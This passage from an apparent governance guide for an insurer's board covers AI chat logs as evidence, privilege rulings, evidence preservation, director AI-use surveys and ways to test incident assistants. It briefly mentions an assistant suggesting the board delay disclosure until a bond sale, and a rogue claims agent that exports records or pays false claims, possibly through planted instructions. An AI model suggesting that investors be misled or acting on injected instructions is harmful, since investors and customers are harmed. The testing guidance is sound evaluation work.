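| An option to wait for the bond sale | The board considered misleading bond buyers | The assistant suggested it and nobody took it up |
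| A draft that says "material", then one that says "under review" | Somebody softened the conclusion | A lawyer removed a conclusion that the disclosure committee had not reached |

"Delay" is an especially bad word to use because the SEC prohibits unreasonable delay. She could instead ask, "Which facts does the disclosure committee still need to judge materiality, and how soon can we get them?", which would also get a more useful answer. But if her real purpose is to protect the bond sale, rewording the question won't make that purpose proper.

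Questions that test management's view can look bad out of context too. If the chair asks the assistant to argue that no outsider was involved, the chair should state in the request that this is a test. Notes that directors write before they see the assistant's summary may also become evidence, so directors should include the reasons for any guess they write down.

A recent case shows how damaging an AI-written plan can be. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought a studio and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's sales were high enough. According to Vice Chancellor Will's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Krafton's chief executive feared looking like a "pushover" and asked ChatGPT for help. Its plan included locking down the studio's publishing rights. Will quoted the plan at length and found that Krafton followed most of it over the next month.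 She ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive, whom it had dismissed.

The case was a contract dispute, and Krafton's internal messages were damaging even without the plan. But the plan gave the judge a list of steps to compare with what the company did next. If the insurer's assistant recommended searching the database server for other ways in and nobody did, a shareholder could compare that advice with the company's actions in the same way.

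### Which exchanges are privileged?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The separate work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. US courts began applying both to AI tools in 2026.

In the best-known case, *United States v. Heppner*, an executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to write about his possible defence, and federal agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that privilege did not protect them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' inputs and disclose them to others, including regulators. The executive had also acted without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff wrote that if they had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like a lawyer's agent.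 Work-product protection failed because his lawyers had not asked for the documents, which did not reflect their strategy.

Rakoff added in a footnote that the executive had waived privilege over any information from his lawyers that he put into Claude. A director of the insurer who pastes the general counsel's memo into a personal account could therefore lose privilege over the memo's contents.

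On 10 February, the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff representing herself in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. According to Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*, the magistrate judge called AI programs "tools, not persons" and held that a party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that he did not address attorney-client privilege.

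Goodwin attributes the different outcomes to the difference between privilege and work-product protection, because disclosure to almost any outsider can end privilege. But Rakoff rejected work-product protection too, so the outcome also depends on who prepared the material and for whom.

Four later rulings draw further distinctions. eDiscovery Today's *Use of AI Does Not Eliminate All Expectations of Privacy, Says Court* (2026) covers the first in the table, and Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) covers the other three.

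| Ruling in 2026 | Who used the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, 30 March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | He could claim work-product protection but had to name any tool he used with confidential information |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, federal court in Connecticut, 18 May | An expert witness | The judge ordered the party to hand over her prompts; the order was on hold in July |
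| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | A principal of a company that had lawyers | The chats were protected, but the company had to disclose the material shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | The judge blocked a subpoena to the AI provider |

The Texas judge declined to follow *Heppner* because the state's rule also covers material that a party prepares for itself. So the insurer's protection could depend on where shareholders sue. In the Connecticut case, the expert's prompts were part of the method behind her evidence, and the other side was entitled to test that method. If the insurer plans to use its outside investigator as an expert witness, it should keep the investigator's prompts from the start.

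Most people who used AI to prepare a lawsuit won protection for their chats. But on Monday, the insurer's directors are using it to decide whether to stop an agent and what to tell investors, decisions they would have to make even if nobody sued. Spencer Fane warns that the analysis of whether chats are protected "changes entirely" for business decisions and regulatory compliance. Even if the chats qualify as work product, an opponent may still obtain them by showing a substantial need for them.

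All six rulings came from trial courts, and none involved a board handling an incident. The directors should therefore assume that an opponent may read their ordinary questions. For legal questions, the general counsel can direct the work in a separate workspace and document that she did so. Copying her into every business discussion would not turn those discussions into legal advice.

### Why deleting the chats won't help

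A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After a leak this large, the insurer should assume on Monday morning that this duty applies. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order a remedy when a party loses irreplaceable electronic evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against it.

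Deleting chat logs often fails to remove the evidence. Krafton's chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The court still learned about one deleted chat because he had told a colleague on Slack about ChatGPT's latest answer, that the payment would be difficult to cancel. The takeover plan survived because he had sent it to another executive. The court's opinion also records the deletions.

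The AI provider may hold copies too. Goodwin describes a copyright case in which a court ordered a provider to preserve all its chat logs, including "temporary" chats and conversations that users had deleted. The order did not cover customers with enterprise agreements or terms under which the provider stores nothing. Such terms would leave fewer stray copies, but the insurer should agree to them before an incident, because a judge could see a switch on Monday afternoon as another form of deletion.

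Goodwin recommends deleting records on a fixed schedule that stops automatically when the company issues a legal hold (an instruction to keep evidence). In *Your Next Litigation Hold Should Cover AI Chat Logs*, Wright and Goldberg (2026) call for these holds to include AI conversations. The insurer's hold should also cover directors' personal accounts, the laptops it keeps off the company network, and any meeting transcripts.

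### How many directors already use AI?

Most directors who answer surveys now report using AI for board work. Morrison's *AI* summarises a survey by *Corporate Board Member* magazine and the Diligent Institute, which is part of a company that sells board software. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) draws on responses from members of the Society for Corporate Governance. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* is from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), and the *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) is from OnBoard, which also sells board software.

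| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI in board work | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% in the past six months | 54% said their company had no policy on directors' use |
| Deloitte | Governance staff at 92 public and 14 private companies | 71% at public companies didn't know whether directors had used it for meetings | 51% of public companies had no policy for the board |
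| NHH | Norwegian board members | 75% | More than 80% had no formal guidelines |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, including directors | 92% of directors in the past six months | 60% of directors had no formal policy |

The vendors' figures may be too high because their surveys may mainly reach customers and people who already like technology. Diligent's 82% also includes directors who only asked a tool about an unfamiliar technical topic. Even a random sample as small as Diligent's would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

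OnBoard has an interest in alarming its readers, since it recommends buying a secure AI system. It describes ChatGPT and Copilot as consumer-grade, although companies can buy business versions of both. It reports that 88% of respondents whose boards enforce a written AI policy said their board's effectiveness had improved, compared with 55% of those without a policy. These are self-assessments, and only 32 respondents had an enforced policy. OnBoard acknowledges that boards with enforced policies tend to be larger or better resourced.

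Deloitte's result does not show that few directors use AI, because a company secretary can't see what a director types at home and "unsure" is often the honest answer. The Norwegian researchers were not selling software, but they recruited partly through LinkedIn groups and other board networks, and their 75% includes cautious experiments. They found that only 19% used AI regularly, meaning at least once a week.

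The surveys' findings are more consistent on the lack of rules and the use of public tools. In Diligent's survey, 49% of directors said publicly available tools were in use for board work, and 37% said the company's own tools were. In Norway, 82% used public services. So at least one of the insurer's directors has probably put board papers into a tool the company has never checked.

### What a board policy has to settle

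The policy should name the tools that directors may use and ban personal accounts for board work once those tools are ready. Goodwin recommends contracts that stop the provider from training on the company's data and set dates for deletion.

The policy should also list information that directors may not enter, even into approved tools. At the insurer, this could include customers' records, passwords, ransom limits and the general counsel's advice, except in a workspace that she controls. She should also decide when an assistant may help with legal questions. No AI tool should transcribe privileged discussions.

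The policy needs to set a retention period for each type of record and name a person who can stop deletion at any hour. A lawyer may want short periods to limit what opponents in a lawsuit can find, but the committee may later need the records to prove that it asked good questions. Keeping ordinary chats for ninety days might be a reasonable compromise, as long as the approved minutes preserve the committee's reasoning.

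Only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey had a policy that expected a person to review AI output or validate its sources. The insurer's AI policy should require a named person to check any AI-generated statement the committee relies on.

Goodwin advises keeping the approved minutes as the only official record, without a full transcript beside them, because differences between the two invite claims that somebody cleaned up the minutes. If an AI tool drafts the minutes, a person who attended should correct them, since these tools can attribute a remark to the wrong speaker. The minutes should say how an assistant contributed and on whom the directors relied. For Monday's noon call, they might read:

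> The head of security reported that the claims agent's account had exported about 210,000 customer records. She had used an AI assistant to prepare the timeline, and an analyst had checked the export against the database log. Nobody had confirmed the cause. Directors asked what evidence would distinguish a stolen password from planted instructions or an error by the agent. Relying on her report, the committee supported pausing the agent and asked for an update at 18:00.

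If nobody had checked the log by noon, the minutes should say so, and the secretary should leave that statement unchanged after the analyst finishes checking the log at three.

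## How can a committee test the assistant before it needs it?

To measure the accuracy of the tools approved in its policy, the insurer needs to test them on cases where it already knows the answer. Directors may be tempted to judge by impression instead. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a Finnish chair who had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy retreat. ChatGPT's recommendations matched the board's, which made the board more confident in both its strategy and the tool. The match doesn't show that the tool was accurate, because a tool that agrees with everybody would have produced the same result.

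### Replaying an old incident

In a back-test, the committee replays a past incident to see what the assistant would have concluded at each stage. Suppose a thief used a contractor's stolen password to copy the insurer's files in 2024, and the security team took nine days to work out what had happened.

An analyst first writes an answer key that lists the cause, the affected systems, the number of records and the notices the insurer owed. She does this before anyone runs the assistant, so that nobody can adjust the key to fit the assistant's answers.

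She then sorts the evidence by the time the team obtained it. If a log entry recorded a login at 02:00 but nobody retrieved it until 16:00, it belongs in the 16:00 folder. Putting it in the 08:00 folder would give the assistant information that the real team did not yet have. She also renames files whose names reveal the answer, such as "stolen password timeline".

The analyst gives the assistant the 08:00 folder, with web search and access to other company documents switched off. The assistant answers a fixed set of questions, such as how likely it is that an outsider was responsible, how many records left the company's systems and which legal deadlines are running. The analyst saves the answers, adds the next folder and asks the same questions again. Afterwards, a colleague compares each set of answers with the key.

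The choice of cases can also give answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If he already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. If every case in the insurer's test is a break-in, an assistant that always blames a hacker will get a perfect score. The test should also include harmless alerts, faulty updates and mistakes by AI agents. Even then, it will probably overstate the assistant's ability, because incidents with a known cause tend to be the ones that left good evidence.

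### Usually right, but far too sure

The Brier score accounts for how confident the assistant was, which a count of correct answers does not. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

The table compares two assistants on four invented cases. Each assistant estimated the probability that an outsider was responsible.

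| Case | Outsider responsible? | Assistant A | Squared gap | Assistant B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted customer files | Yes | 97% | 0.0009 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| Large overnight transfer | No | 2% | 0.0004 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Suspicious password reset | Yes | 98% | 0.0004 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| Missing claims records | No | 99% | 0.9801 | 75% | 0.5625 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.245** | | **0.188** |

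Both assistants favoured the right answer in three cases out of four. But A's score is barely better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, because A was almost certain in the case it got wrong. A committee that saw only "75% accuracy" would not know that A's "99%" deserves little trust.

Like an accuracy score, a Brier score needs a baseline. If outsiders caused 90% of the incidents in a test, a program that always gave a 90% probability that an outsider was responsible would score 0.09.

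### What twenty cases can show

Suppose the assistant identifies the cause correctly in 18 of 20 incidents. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%, so it could plausibly be wrong in three incidents out of ten. (Intervals calculated with a good method contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests.)

These figures use the Wilson method, one of those that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The usual textbook formula would give an interval from 77% to an impossible 103%.

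| Correct answers | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

A small test is better at showing that an assistant is bad than at showing that it is good. If the insurer requires 90% accuracy, 10 correct answers out of 20 is enough to reject the assistant, but even 20 out of 20 doesn't establish that the assistant meets the requirement.

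Replaying each incident at several points in time doesn't solve this problem. Five incidents with four folders each produce 20 answers, but one misunderstood log can spoil all four answers about an incident. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small tests, even the standard correction for related questions gave unreliable confidence intervals. The insurer could count one answer per incident, such as the one at noon, and use the others to see how the assistant's answers changed.

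### Incidents the model has already read about

Investigators' detailed public accounts make well-known incidents convenient test cases, but a model may have been trained on those accounts. If the insurer tests a recent model on July's attack on Hugging Face, the model may recall OpenAI's report instead of working out the cause.

Telling a model to forget what happened doesn't work reliably. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, with instructions to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on events from their training period than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after 2022, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

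Even a partial memory of the outcome inflates the score considerably. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leaked knowledge as moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from an honest estimate to the truth, which reduces its squared error to (1 − *w*)² of what it would have been. Moving the forecast halfway therefore cuts the squared error by 75%.

Web search can also leak the answer. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google searches restricted to pages from before each question's opening date. For 71% of 393 questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, often because someone had updated an old page. On a subset of 93 questions, a model looked much better at forecasting when strongly leaking pages let it read what happened next. Its Brier score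 was 0.108 with those pages and 0.242 with clean ones (lower is better).

One common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end. Zhang and Stadie show that higher scores on earlier events don't prove the model had already seen the outcomes. Four of the five leading models they tested did better on older questions, even though all the answers postdated their training. A model may know more about the period just before its cutoff, which helps it forecast events soon afterwards.

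Unpublished incidents are therefore the best test cases. If the insurer has too few, it can add public ones from after the model's release, or invent some and write the answer key itself. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a few months after a model's stated cutoff, because the real cutoff may be later. The insurer could also ask the model what it knows about a case before testing it on that case. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), some models claim to recognise past events but get the facts wrong, so the analyst should check both whether the model claims to remember the case and what it recalls.

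The insurer's cases also have to stay private, and the ban on training in its AI contracts should stop developers from training on them. Defense One (2026) reports that a new NIST testing programme similarly gives models blind data that developers are not meant to use for training.

### One group with the assistant, one without

A back-test measures the assistant alone, but the committee also needs to know how people use its answers. The committee can test this in a tabletop exercise, in which small groups talk through a realistic scenario under time pressure. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) notes that these exercises are much simpler to run than technical simulations and also suit people in less technical roles.

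The insurer could recruit eight directors and executives and randomly split them into two groups of four. Both groups get the same invented case, in which the claims agent has started behaving strangely. They have the same logs, access lists and contracts, but only one group has the assistant.

The organisers plant an error in the assistant's first summary, which states that the agent can't reach the payment system, although the access list shows that it can. A group that trusts the summary may block the agent's file transfers but leave its payments running. At 09:00 in the scenario, the agent starts paying false claims. The organisers should write this summary beforehand, because a live assistant might not make the mistake.

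The chair can tell everyone that some of the material may be wrong, as in a real incident, without saying where. The groups should then swap roles for a second case with no planted error. Otherwise the exercise would only compare people without an assistant to people with a deliberately faulty one, and the committee wouldn't learn whether the assistant helps when it works normally.

| Measure | What to record | What to watch for |
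|---|---|---|
| Time to containment | Minutes until the group orders a step that would stop the harm | A quick order that leaves the payments running does not count |
| Missed duties | Differences between the group's list of notices and one the lawyers prepared | Duties the group invented |
| Errors caught | Who noticed the planted error, when, and from which document | True statements the group wrongly rejected |
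| Changes of mind | Each person's private view of the cause and best response, before and after the summary | Changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right |

A test that measures missed duties reflects a real problem. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, finds that companies often bring in their lawyers only after the technical team has escalated an incident, and miss regulatory deadlines as a result.

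Someone could also play the agent's vendor and release logs only when a group asks for them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which governments had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share.

The groups should then go through their decisions together. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) calls this reflection crucial but finds that organisers focus more on planning and running the exercise. At the insurer, this discussion would be the time to show everyone the line in the access list that contradicted the summary.

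A single exercise can expose a weakness but can't prove that the assistant helps, because with only two groups, one unusually careful person could produce the whole difference between them. A trade association could learn much more by running the same cases at 20 companies and pooling the results.

### What published trials have found

In a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The scenario was more complex than those the Air Force usually covers in training. The result suggests that AI can help with planning under pressure, but it is only a partial parallel for a committee because the experiment didn't test whether people plan better with a tool than without one.

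Medical trials have compared people working with and without an AI tool. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. An assistant can therefore do well in a back-test without measurably improving the work of the people who use it.

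Most of these trials gave participants all the facts at once, which wouldn't happen in a real incident. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later trial in which information arrived in stages and the model brought a modest improvement. The committee's exercise should also release its evidence gradually.

### What NACD and NIST leave untested

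The incident response tool for boards in NACD's 2026 handbook recommends regular tabletop exercises that match the company's own risks. It suggests asking management whether it has held a realistic one in the past 12 months. The sample answer describes one exercise on ransomware and another on phishing emails written with AI. Other questions cover detection times, backups and lessons from earlier incidents.

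These questions would show whether the insurer has practised, but the incident-response tool has no question about whether anyone has tested the assistant that managers or directors use. It treats AI mainly as a threat or a means of detection. The committee could add its own question, such as "In our last exercise, who noticed the error in the AI summary?"

NIST's draft *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (August 2026) explains how to use generative AI with the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a common set of goals for managing cyber risk. It covers three uses: checking whether policies fit the framework, describing the company's current security and setting out its security target. Some of its sample prompts tell the tool to cite its sources and list gaps in the evidence. NIST asks companies to choose an approved tool, have qualified people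 review its output and consider comparing several tools.

The draft has no accuracy test or pass mark, and NIST states that its examples are not "assurance methodologies". The examples also concern planning documents, which staff can correct over several weeks. A tool that handles them well might still fail when it has to work quickly from incomplete logs during an incident.

NIST's practice files are still useful for a first trial because they describe a fictitious bank and contain no real customer data. The insurer could delete one policy from the set and see whether the assistant reports the gap or makes something up. The files can't replace private cases, because they are public and future models may have been trained on them.

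### After a model update

NIST warns that the output from its exercise is "point-in-time" and that results can change. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the assistant the insurer tested. The vendor may replace the model or change its hidden instructions, and the insurer may connect the assistant to new data. Any of these changes could make the assistant better at producing timelines but worse at finding the cause.

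Repeating the back-test takes little work because the folders and answer keys already exist. But there can be important changes between versions even when their totals are similar. Suppose the old version got 18 of 20 cases right, and the new one gets three of those wrong but corrects one earlier mistake, for a total of 16. If the two versions were equally good and differed on four cases, the new one would do worse on at least three of them about 31% of the time, so the lower score is weak evidence of a general decline. The analyst should still read the three new failures, because all of them might involve planted instructions.

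An update can also make the test less reliable, because the newer model may have learned about public incidents used in the test that happened after the old model's training ended. Its score could then rise without any improvement in its reasoning. The insurer should replace those cases and keep a few private ones that nobody uses to adjust the assistant's instructions.

The contract should require the vendor to announce updates and let the insurer keep using the tested version until it has tested the new one. If the vendor has to replace a model immediately for security reasons, the committee should treat the new version as untested and have people do the tasks it had approved for the old one.
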